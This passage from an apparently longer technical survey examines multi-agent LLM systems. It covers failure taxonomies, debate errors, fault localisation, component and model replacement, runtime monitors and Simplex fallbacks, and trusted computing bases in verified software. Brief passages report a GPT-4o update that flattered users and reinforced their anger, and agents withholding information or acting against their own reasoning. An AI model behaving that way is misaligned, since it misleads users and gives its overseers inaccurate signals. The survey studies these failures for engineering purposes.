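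### One agent or several on the same budget

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with groups on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents whose outputs are joined, peers that debate, workers under an orchestrator, and a hybrid of the last two. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. All the arrangements had the same prompts and tools, and each group shared a single agent's computing budget.

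The last two columns show how much the success rate changed relative to a single agent:

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | With an orchestrator | With independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
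| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The orchestrator raised the success rate on the finance tasks from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent agents lowered the success rate on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all groups and benchmarks was −0.3%.

The finance tasks divide naturally into parts that agents can do without waiting for each other. One agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess its operations. In PlanCraft, each action depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three actions by looking up the recipe, placing the six blocks and crafting the wall. A group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed to be a separate job, and used much of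 its budget on messages.

The token budgets may not have been fully equal. Kim and colleagues report that all arrangements used the same number of reasoning tokens, but also that a single agent had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a hybrid group. Their success rates were almost the same (46.6% and 45.2%), so these statements can both be true only if the matched budget did not count some of the tokens the groups wrote.

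### How far the results predict a new design

The statistical model picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model that used only the language model's capability. But the held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates on an entirely new kind of task is much harder.

Measurements of how the agents coordinated added little to the forecasts. A simple version of the forecasting model, which used only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0% of the variation in performance, compared with 37.3% for the full version.

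Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. They call it their most robust finding, but their statistics don't support that. The term in their statistical model that expresses the rule, which combines single-agent success with the number of agents, became much less certain once they accounted for similarities between results on the same benchmark. The term that held up shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for groups.

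The table gives another reason not to rely on the rule alone. In three of the benchmarks, a single agent succeeds on 32% to 35% of the tasks, yet adding an orchestrator changes the success rate by between −19% and +81%. An engineer would do better to ask first whether the task divides into parts that don't depend on each other's results.

### What the 17-fold error figure measures

In this study's best-known result, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the transcripts, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. They don't mean that a group gives 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. A single agent already fails on 53% of the tasks, so even a group that failed on every task would have less than twice as many failures.

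The ratio of failed tasks is about 1.1 to 1.3, according to Kim and colleagues. Their overall success rates give a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for groups with an orchestrator. The 17.2 figure also has no statistically significant effect on performance once the model includes the other measurements. The calculation at the start of this section requires the error rate of each step and the share of errors that a checker repairs, and neither 17.2 nor 4.4 provides them.

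### What goes wrong in the transcripts

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified the failures in 1,642 runs of seven agent systems. Six experts first read about 150 transcripts, each averaging more than 15,000 lines, and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure called MAST. The list has three groups:

| Group | Share of all labelled failures | Most common kinds |
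|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps; not recognising that the task is finished; breaking the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning; drifting off the task; not asking for clarification |
| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly; checking too little or not at all; stopping too early |

Three experts then labelled 15 of the transcripts independently and reached an agreement of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They had refined the definitions together between rounds, so people who know only the written definitions might agree less. OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the remaining runs. In a comparison with the experts, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of its labels matched theirs.

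In one transcript, logins kept failing because two agents had no contract for sharing information. The agent that operated a phone service had the required username format but didn't send it to the supervisor, which held the user's details, and the supervisor didn't request it. In another case, a group of agents wrote a chess program that compiled and passed its reviews even though it broke the rules of chess, because no agent had tested it against those rules.

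The labels identify flaws, which may or may not have caused the run to fail. In one comparison of two systems, incorrect checks appeared in 17% to 20% of successful runs and 25% to 28% of failed ones. Not recognising the end of a task appeared only in failed runs, so that flaw may be more serious.

### Which failures come from interaction

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes between failures that a single agent also has, which may become more or less common when agents are combined, and new failures that the combination creates. Most of the MAST labels could belong to the first kind, since a single agent can also repeat steps, drift off its task or act against its own reasoning. Only four kinds in the middle group are mainly about an exchange with someone else: restarting a conversation, not asking for clarification, withholding information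 and ignoring another agent's input. Together they make up about 12% of the labels. The true share of interaction failures may be higher, because a poor check by a separate reviewer is also a failure between agents.

*ToMAS* (2026) gives another hint that clear cases are rare. It describes a search of MAST runs labelled with misalignment for cases that depend on what one agent knows about another. The search produced 39 clean test items, although one system alone supplied 217 runs. Some rejected runs may have contained real interaction failures that were hard to turn into test items.

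Kim and colleagues counted misread messages, conflicts over who does what and mismatched views of the environment as coordination failures. The failure rate was 1.8% with an orchestrator, 3.2% among peers and 12.4% in hybrid groups, which had the most complicated communication rules. Omitting facts established earlier was more common. A single agent did this at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%, and an orchestrator reduced the rate to 8.3%, so interaction can remove errors as well as add them.

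### Debates that fail to correct a wrong answer

A study of debates separates the two effects more directly. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks, mostly with open-weight models, and examined the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. They found that the agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of these debates and reached a faulty consensus in 83.4%.

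The first figure is weak evidence about causes, since a long debate that ends with the wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents stuck to a misreading of the question in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones.

Pitre and colleagues also compared the first majority with the final answer, including in debates that ended well:

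| First majority | Final answer | Share of debates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.6% |
| Right | Right | 35.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 20.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.6% |

Overall, debate raised the share of right answers from 39% to 56%. Much of this gain came from medical questions, where 56% of debates went from wrong to right. On ethical questions, debate made the results worse, with 12.3% of debates going from right to wrong and only 3.3% from wrong to right. About 92% of all debates that ended wrong had started with a wrong majority, so most of these failures were initial errors that the discussion didn't correct.

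Letting agents search for documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Increasing the group from three agents to seven had no significant effect, and neither did adding a hierarchy or explicit roles. These results come from question answering and short coding tasks, so they may not apply to agents that work on shared files for hours.

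Other designs have their own weaknesses. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one forecast in which peer criticism eliminated a correct minority view, another in which a chain of agents became confident without checking the original evidence, and a third in which a search for consensus drew the agents towards a midpoint. These are single cases, so they don't establish how often such failures happen. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some MAST failures, such as a conversation reset, don't arise when agents work for different people and keep private information, while other failures arise only because the agents serve different people.

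### Locating the fault

To repair a group of agents, an engineer needs to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Language models are not yet reliable at identifying this. *AgenTracer* reports that general reasoning models were usually less than 10% accurate, and that a small model trained for the task beat much larger ones by up to 18%.

The judges also disagree with each other. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), three judges from different model families examined 57 runs and all chose exactly the same step in only three of them. Judges based on GPT-6 found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Those mistakes may be real, because successful runs often contain errors, but such a judge is a poor detector of failure. GPT-5.5 and o3 found no mistake in about a quarter of the failed runs.

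A better way to find the step that caused a failure is to replay the run up to a given step, continue it several times and count how often it succeeds. If a step caused the failure, the chance of success should drop at that step. It didn't drop at 9 of the 12 tested steps that a model had identified as the cause, or at 5 of the 10 that a person had identified. These appear to be runs of single agents. With a group of agents, testers must also work out which one was responsible.

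Researchers can also create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps only errors that turn success into failure. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but natural failures may happen only when several errors combine, so that no single step is to blame.

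The pattern of communication between agents can also help reveal faults. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked for tests of interrupted transfers, but the tester added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and these tests passed the next review. Each message looked reasonable beside the one before it, so only someone who knew that the tester was supposed to act on the reviewer's request could see the fault.

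Liu and colleagues gave a judge model the group's communication layout, the usual failure rates for that layout and a short description of its typical problems. They scored the judge from 0 to 1, giving all 14 MAST failures equal weight. With this information, a small model's score rose from 0.173 to 0.350, close to the 0.372 that a stronger model scored without it. The method identifies the kind of failure, but not the agent or step involved.

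The gain may have little to do with layout, because each agent system in the main data has only one layout, so information about the layout also identifies the system that produced the run. On a second dataset with inserted faults and more varied layouts, the small model improved only from 0.304 to 0.321. Most of the labels came from another language model, so even a strong judge's low score may partly reflect wrong labels.

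### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Stronger models clearly remove some failures. Cemri and colleagues ran the same agent system, MetaGPT, with two open-weight models, the weaker CodeLlama and the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder, on 100 programming tasks each:

| Failure | Runs with CodeLlama | Runs with Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 99 | 35 |
| Not recognising the end of the task | 76 | 3 |
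| Drifting off the task | 57 | 0 |
| Checking too little or not at all | 55 | 51 |
| Stopping too early | 26 | 47 |

The stronger model stayed on task much better, but it was only slightly more likely to check its work and was more likely to stop too early. A better model can't run a test the design never calls for. Cemri and colleagues infer that better models alone will not be enough. Their evidence comes from models that are now old, and a sufficiently capable agent might notice a missing test and add it.

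Stronger models also weaken the case for using a group. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) found that the advantage of groups shrank when Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the older ChatGPT models in published systems. The groups read 4 to 220 times as many input tokens as a single agent. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent groups, reports that stronger models brought inconsistent gains and that how a run unfolded mattered more. The newest models in the main comparison by Kim and colleagues were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their numerical thresholds need retesting on current models.

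### Choosing and testing a design

An engineer can sensibly start with a single agent, then try a group on the same tasks with the same total budget, counting every message toward that budget. Each version needs many runs, because results vary even when nothing changes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each, and on 45 of them it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. With only 20 tasks per configuration, as in two of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

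The evidence for structured messages is mostly indirect. MetaGPT gives its agents fixed written procedures, while ChatDev has pairs of agents discuss each sub-task. With the same model, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures of design and of alignment between agents, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the fewer failures to the message format. Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard formats are enough, because an agent may still fail to identify what information another needs.

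A reasonable compromise is to use fixed fields for anything a program can check, such as a username, a unit, a file version or a test result, and leave the reasoning as free text. A required field for the username format would probably have prevented the failed logins, but it would not have stopped the reviewer from accepting the wrong tests, because those could have been in a valid format.

Reliability also depends on where checks are placed. Suppose a checker detects 80% of errors but can't repair them, so the agents retry once. With the ten steps from the start of this section, checking after every step gives a success rate of 89% and adds an average of 0.4 repeated steps. Checking only at the end, and restarting from the first step if the checker detects a failure, gives 79% and adds an average of 3.2 steps. Early checks are therefore more worthwhile when they take little time or compute.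 Both success rates are too high if the second attempt tends to repeat the first mistake, or if the checker is a copy of the same model and misses the same errors.

Checks on single steps can't replace a final check against the original request. Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev so that it finished only when a senior agent confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews. In a test of only 32 tasks, this raised the number of working programs from 8 (25.0%) to 13 (40.6%). Improving only the agents' instructions raised it to 11 (34.4%). Where possible, the final check should also use something other than the agents' opinions, such as running the program or looking up the source. Two agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together, so permissions need a separate check for the whole group.

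## Replacing a part and watching its assumptions in use

A new part is safe to swap in if it satisfies a refinement of the old part's contract. Most learned parts have no contract, so teams usually compare average scores instead. A higher score gives much weaker assurance, because the new part may make fewer errors overall but more of the errors that harm the parts after it.

### How a better part can make the system worse

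*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) considers systems in which a downstream model uses an upstream model's output. It calls a new upstream model a self-defeating improvement if it does better on its own test but makes the downstream model do worse on its test, even after engineers retrain the downstream model on the new outputs.

To explain how this happens, they split the downstream model's avoidable error into three terms. Let E<sub>0</sub> be the lowest error that any method could achieve on the downstream task, and E<sub>1</sub> the lowest that any downstream model could achieve with this upstream model. E<sub>2</sub> is the lowest error for the chosen type of downstream model, and E<sub>3</sub> is the error of the model that training actually produces. Then

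E<sub>3</sub> − E<sub>0</sub> = (E<sub>1</sub> − E<sub>0</sub>) + (E<sub>2</sub> − E<sub>1</sub>) + (E<sub>3</sub> − E<sub>2</sub>).

The first bracketed term is the upstream error. It grows if the new upstream model discards information the downstream model uses. For example, a model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs the same way, which leaves a downstream model unable to tell breeds apart.

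The second bracket is the downstream approximation error, which grows if the downstream model is too simple to use the better outputs. Suppose an alarm must ring below 10 degrees and above 30, but can only compare its input with one threshold. The old temperature model reports every cold room as hotter than 30 degrees, so a threshold of 30 works perfectly. A new model reports cold rooms correctly, so no single threshold can make the alarm ring for both cold and hot rooms without also ringing for those in between.

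The third bracket is the downstream estimation error, which occurs when the downstream model could represent the right rule but training doesn't find it, usually because there are too few examples. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on only six examples. With more accurate inputs, the best boundary between the two classes becomes a more complicated curve, and six points aren't enough to find it.

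They also tested a system that locates cars and pedestrians with two cameras. Its depth model estimates disparity, the distance an object shifts between the two images. An object's distance from the cameras is a constant divided by its disparity, so the same disparity error causes a larger distance error for objects farther away. The old depth model was trained to minimise distance errors, and the new one to minimise disparity errors. The new model reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. The error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.20 beyond that.

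Wu and colleagues then retrained two kinds of detector on each depth model's output. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding more objects with fewer false detections:

| Detector | Old depth model | New depth model | Perfect depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
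| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained only on those within 20 m | 30.5 | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained only on those within 20 m | 44.1 | 46.1 | 62.2 |

Car detection probably got worse because most cars are far away, which makes this an upstream error. The drop is only about one point, so another training run might change it. That is less likely for the drop of almost seven points with one pedestrian detector. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model is better, so lost information can't explain the result. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues left those out of the training data, the new depth model gave better results than the old one with both detectors. For Point-RCNN, however, the score only returned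 to about its original level.

### Measuring a repair before building it

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, estimated how much improving a component would improve the whole system before anyone built the improvement. They studied the captioning program that described a blender on a cake. They paid people to correct the output of its detector, language model or ranking model by hand, ran any remaining parts on the corrected output, and had people rate the captions.

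One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector wrongly listed a computer as well. After a correction removed the computer from the list, the language model, which never receives the picture, treated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely and wrote about a non-existent person instead.

Across 1,000 photographs, the corrections had these effects:

| Part corrected | Satisfactory captions |
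|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranking model | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranking model. The gains from correcting each part separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, so on average the parts contributed almost independently. Even when the average gains nearly add up, a correction can make some captions worse. Correcting only the detector's verbs slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%, because the language model often couldn't form sensible sentences with them.

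### Replacing the language model in an application

Applications that use a hosted language model must replace it when the provider retires it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) estimates from changes to public code that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Some of these applications were no longer in active use, and reviewers classed only 40% of the late moves as repairs to a live product. An evaluation or regression test was mentioned in 4.5% of the change descriptions. In one application, the error handling hid the failure by labeling every dog a golden retriever.

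Hiding the model behind an interface layer didn't make teams act sooner. The median change was 20 added lines with a layer and 8 without, although Kim concludes that a layer makes the change smaller. The difference may arise because applications with a layer are larger. Fine-tuned applications needed a median of 693 added lines, because fine-tuning can't be carried over to a new base model.

Even a timely replacement that scores better on average can do worse on individual cases. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 benchmark questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. In the six comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions were reliably worse. They chose benchmarks that the models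 neither always passed nor always failed, so easier workloads may show fewer changes.

A single run per question is a poor way to find reliable regressions. When Xu and Wu drew one run per model at random, only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions appeared as a change from right to wrong. Another 88 questions appeared to get worse but weren't reliable regressions.

The effect of replacing a model can also depend on how strictly the receiving program reads its answers. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 points when the scoring allowed small differences in format. A person might not notice the change, but a program that requires an exact format could stop working.

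Many replacements go well. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-support product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They rejected two candidates that couldn't reliably produce the required XML format. Seven of the other ten candidates gave more correct answers than the old model on both test sets, with little or no change to the prompt. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, found that improving one part, with the others fixed, often improves the whole. Choosing a model for each part in turn raised accuracy by 5% to 70% over using one model throughout, but they acknowledge that the rule doesn't always hold.

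A replacement model can also pick up its predecessor's behavior from saved history. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through series of shopping, travel and research tasks. When a large Qwen model took over from a small one, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9% with a summary, both lower than when it had done the earlier tasks itself. When the small model took over from the large one, it completed 28.6% with the full history and 14.7% with a summary. An engineer who restores an old model may therefore need to restore its history too.

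Rewriting an instruction needs the same care as replacing a model. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) measures how much accuracy language models lose when a pipeline splits a maths problem into stages. For one model, rewriting a single stage's instruction raised the loss from 4.5 to 36.5 points.

### Several safe changes at once

Changes that pass separate tests can still cause harm when combined, as with the feature interactions in telephone networks. *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes a detector of forged medical images that improves over 20 rounds while its weights stay fixed. In each round, a language model examines the detector's errors and proposes notes, instructions and small image-analysis tools. The system accepts a proposal only if it causes no net loss on recent images and reduces the number of correct answers on 100 validation images by at most one.

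In round 10 of one run, the system accepted seven changes at once (three notes, a rewritten instruction and three changes to tools). Each had passed alone. The original detector recognised 99% of forgeries but only 60% of genuine images. After the seven changes, it recognised genuine images more reliably than forgeries, and ten more rounds did not undo this. The run ended with 72% of forgeries and 94% of genuine images recognised. Overall accuracy rose from 79.5% to 83%, so the drop in forgery detection did not show in the average. Chen and Feng now reject a whole batch of changes if the recognition rate for either class changes markedly.

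A programming error also disabled their acceptance test for a day, so every proposal passed. The affected run ended at 69.5% accuracy, while the same configuration later reached 87.0% with a working test. They attribute the full difference to the test, but two repeats of the working version reached only 76.5% and 74.5%, so chance probably accounts for part of it. A team can check its acceptance test by submitting a change it knows is harmful.

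OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a similar explanation for an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and reinforce their anger and doubts. Several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened a training signal that limited flattery. The automated tests and user trials had good results, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. The model's behaviour seemed slightly off to some expert testers. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began a full rollback four days later.

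### A procedure for changing a part

These cases support the following procedure:

1. If the part has a contract, check the replacement against it. Properties that engineers have proved from the contract need no further tests, provided the rest of the system hasn't changed.
2. Otherwise, save real cases, including ones the old system handled well. Run both versions several times on each case, and count the cases that got worse separately from the average.
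3. Test the new part in place before changing anything else. Then retest every part that uses its output, directly or through other parts, and the whole system. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends both kinds of test, because component tests can miss integration faults and whole-system tests make it hard to find the cause.
4. Add changes one at a time and test after each. For seven changes, this takes seven tests instead of the 127 needed for every combination, and it covers every version that will run. If it is too slow, test the batch together and compare each type of error.
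5. Compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as the previous version, because small permitted losses can add up.
6. Keep the old version, its downstream parts and its saved history together, so that a rollback restores a combination that worked.

If replacing an upstream part makes the whole system worse, engineers should first retrain the downstream part on the new outputs. If that fails, they can add training examples to check for estimation error, then try a more flexible model to check for approximation error. If neither helps, the new upstream part has probably lost information the downstream part needs, and engineers should keep the old one or train the new one for a goal closer to the downstream task. Retraining a part also changes its outputs, so engineers need to test everything after it too.

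In language-model applications, adjusting prompts and settings often takes the place of retraining. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports that more capable models typically need less retrieved text, so the best amount can change with the model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes fixing the prompts for failed tests, then running regression tests on the current workload and adding any new failures to the test set. This process cut one company's migration time from a couple of months to a couple of weeks.

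### Checking assumptions during operation

Tests before release can't ensure that a contract's assumptions will stay true. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) treats any guarantee about behaviour as valid only while its assumptions hold. A runtime monitor is a small program that checks those assumptions against measurements while the system runs.

The proof about the crosswind car assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 per step and that the sensor error is at most 0.25. The car can't measure either directly, but a monitor can calculate

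r = s<sub>t+1</sub> − 2s<sub>t</sub> + s<sub>t−1</sub> − N(s<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t−1</sub>).

The car's equations imply that r equals the latest change in the wind plus e<sub>t+1</sub> − 2e<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t−1</sub>. If the assumptions hold, the wind contributes at most 1 and the sensor errors at most 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1. A value of r above 2 or below −2 therefore proves that the model or at least one of its assumptions has failed.

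A smaller value doesn't prove that the assumptions hold. If the sensor always reads 2 units too high, its errors contribute 2 − 4 + 2 = 0 to r, so the monitor can't detect them. The network then steers by the wrong readings, and the contract allows a true position anywhere between −4.25 and 0.25, although the road ends at −3. An error that grows by the same amount at every step also cancels. A second sensor could reveal both faults, unless it has the same error.

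### Switching to a simple controller

Once a monitor detects a problem, the system needs a safe response. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, verified one stands by. A switch gives control to the simple controller early enough for it to keep the system safe.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle. The complex controller can accelerate by at most a, the fallback brakes at b, and the switch checks every T seconds. If the car is travelling at speed v, the complex controller may keep control for one more period only if the distance x to the obstacle satisfies

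x > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms add up to the furthest the car could travel before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the highest speed it could have reached by then. At 20 m/s, with a = 3 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and T = 0.1 seconds, the limit is about 36.4 metres. The braking distance from 20 m/s is 33.3 metres, so a switch that used only this distance could act too late. Engineers must also add the largest possible distance error and any delay in the brakes.

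False alarms can make a fallback harmful. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 gives 0.36 false alarms an hour. If each false alarm triggers an emergency stop and one in 1,000 of those stops causes a collision, the monitor causes 0.00036 collisions an hour. If a real danger occurs once in 10,000 hours and the monitor prevents 90% of the resulting collisions, it prevents 0.00009 collisions an hour, a quarter of the number it causes.

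Requiring three alarms in a row would remove many brief false alarms. It would also delay the switch by 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels at least 4 metres, so the switching distance must increase. A gentler fallback, such as slowing down early, makes each false alarm less disruptive.

A shield corrects individual actions instead of handing over control. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues described shields in 2018 for controllers that learn by trial and error. To build one, a program starts with all the states in a coarse model that don't violate the safety rule. It removes any state in which every available action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to keep the system within the remaining set.

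For the crosswind car, the contract provides a simple shield. If the network's output differs from the ideal change of −2s<sub>t</sub> + s<sub>t−1</sub> by 1.25 or more, the shield uses the ideal change instead. The network and shield together satisfy the contract whatever the network computes, so engineers can replace the network without verifying the new one. In this small example, the formula could steer the car alone. A shield is more useful when the learned controller performs better than any simple safe rule.

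A shield or fallback also needs a limit on how often it intervenes. Gopinath recommends specifying what a system must be able to do as well as what it may do. This would also rule out a dosing network that always outputs zero.

Both designs still depend on their models of the surroundings. If ice reduces the car's braking from 6 to 3 m/s², the switch will still activate the fallback about 36.4 metres from the obstacle, and the car will reach it at more than 13 m/s. A monitor that checks only the distance and speed sensors may not raise an alarm, because their readings can still be accurate. If the switch and the complex controller run on the same computer, a freeze can also disable both. Some Simplex designs therefore put the switch and the fallback on separate hardware.

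## The specifications, proof checkers and runtimes that a proof takes for granted

A verified switch can still fail if the operating system under it freezes, because its proof normally assumes that this won't happen. The trusted computing base of a proof is the software and hardware that the proof assumes to be correct without checking. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) also includes the specification, along with the tools that check the proof and build the program, and the libraries, operating system and hardware that the program runs on. For the crosswind car, the trusted computing base also includes the equations for the wind and the car's motion, and the solver that checked the network.

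### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers, so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on updates, and programmers often make mistakes when they implement such protocols. IronFleet and Verdi are designed to behave like a single reliable server. Chapar is designed to provide a weaker guarantee, that anyone who has seen the effect of an update also sees its cause.

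The researchers read the code, injected network and disk errors, and spent more than eight months looking for bugs, particularly in the protocols. They found 16:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting code, communication | 5 | A duplicated packet makes a server overwrite new data with old |
| Connecting code, disk | 3 | A server erases its old backup before it has written the new one |
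| Connecting code, resource limits | 3 | A server crashes because a message is larger than its buffer |
| Specification | 2 | A test for a violation can never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The connecting code passes data between the verified program and the network or disk, and nobody had verified it. Most of its bugs broke an assumption that the verified part relied on. Chapar's algorithms, for example, assume a reliable network, but its servers sent packets in a way that could lose or duplicate them.

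One of the 11 bugs in this group was in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. When another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server listed the missing entries with a function that calls itself once per entry, and ran out of stack memory. The proof did not cover how much memory the function would need.

IronFleet's specification doesn't require each request to take effect only once. If the network duplicates a request to add 1 to a counter, the specification allows the counter to go up by 2. The server filters out duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness doesn't include this property. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

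IronFleet's tools had more alarming faults. When the prover crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed verification, whatever the program was, because it stopped reading the verifier's output before reaching the crash message. The software also came with incompatible library files that stopped the prover from starting, which triggered this fault.

### A compression library that AI agents proved

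Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Ten AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a library that compresses and decompresses files, and to prove it correct. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in the talk *Lean*, summed up the result as "Not tested. Proved." One of the main theorems states that, for any data d smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(d)) = d.

A library that returned every file unchanged would also have this property. The property applies only to data that the library itself has compressed, so it doesn't determine what happens to a malicious file from someone else. Other lean-zip proofs cover the compression format and the checksums.

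kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of the library in 2026. The tester removed the proofs and documentation so that the code would look ordinary, then asked Claude to find bugs in it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed altered inputs to software until something breaks. In about 19 hours they made 105,823,818 runs without finding a memory fault in the verified code. They did find a crash in an unverified part of lean-zip and a memory overflow in Lean itself.

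Both begin in the parser that opens ZIP archives. It reads the expected data size from the file, then requests that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file that gives its data size as several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about the parser, so the crash doesn't contradict any theorem.

If the file instead gives the largest possible number, 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, it triggers a fault in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. The sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may then read far more data than that into the reserved space. A theorem about a Lean program can't rule this out, because it covers the program as Lean's logic defines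 it and applies to the compiled program only if the runtime matches that definition. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 released until then.

A contract that stopped the parser from requesting more bytes than the file contains would have protected lean-zip from both faults, but it would not have fixed the runtime for other Lean programs.

The 105 million runs are weaker evidence for the proofs than they seem, because the tools mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, which Lean's design largely prevents even in unverified programs. No theorems had been proved about the parser, and its own code didn't corrupt memory either.

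### When the proof checker is wrong

Proof assistants such as Lean reduce their trusted computing base by using a small program, called a kernel, to check every proof. Other tools, including AI systems, can search for a proof by any method, but they must produce it as a series of elementary steps, each of which the kernel checks. A bug in the kernel can cause a false theorem to be accepted. A bug in a search tool shouldn't have that effect, though it may prevent a proof from being found.

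On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days after publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

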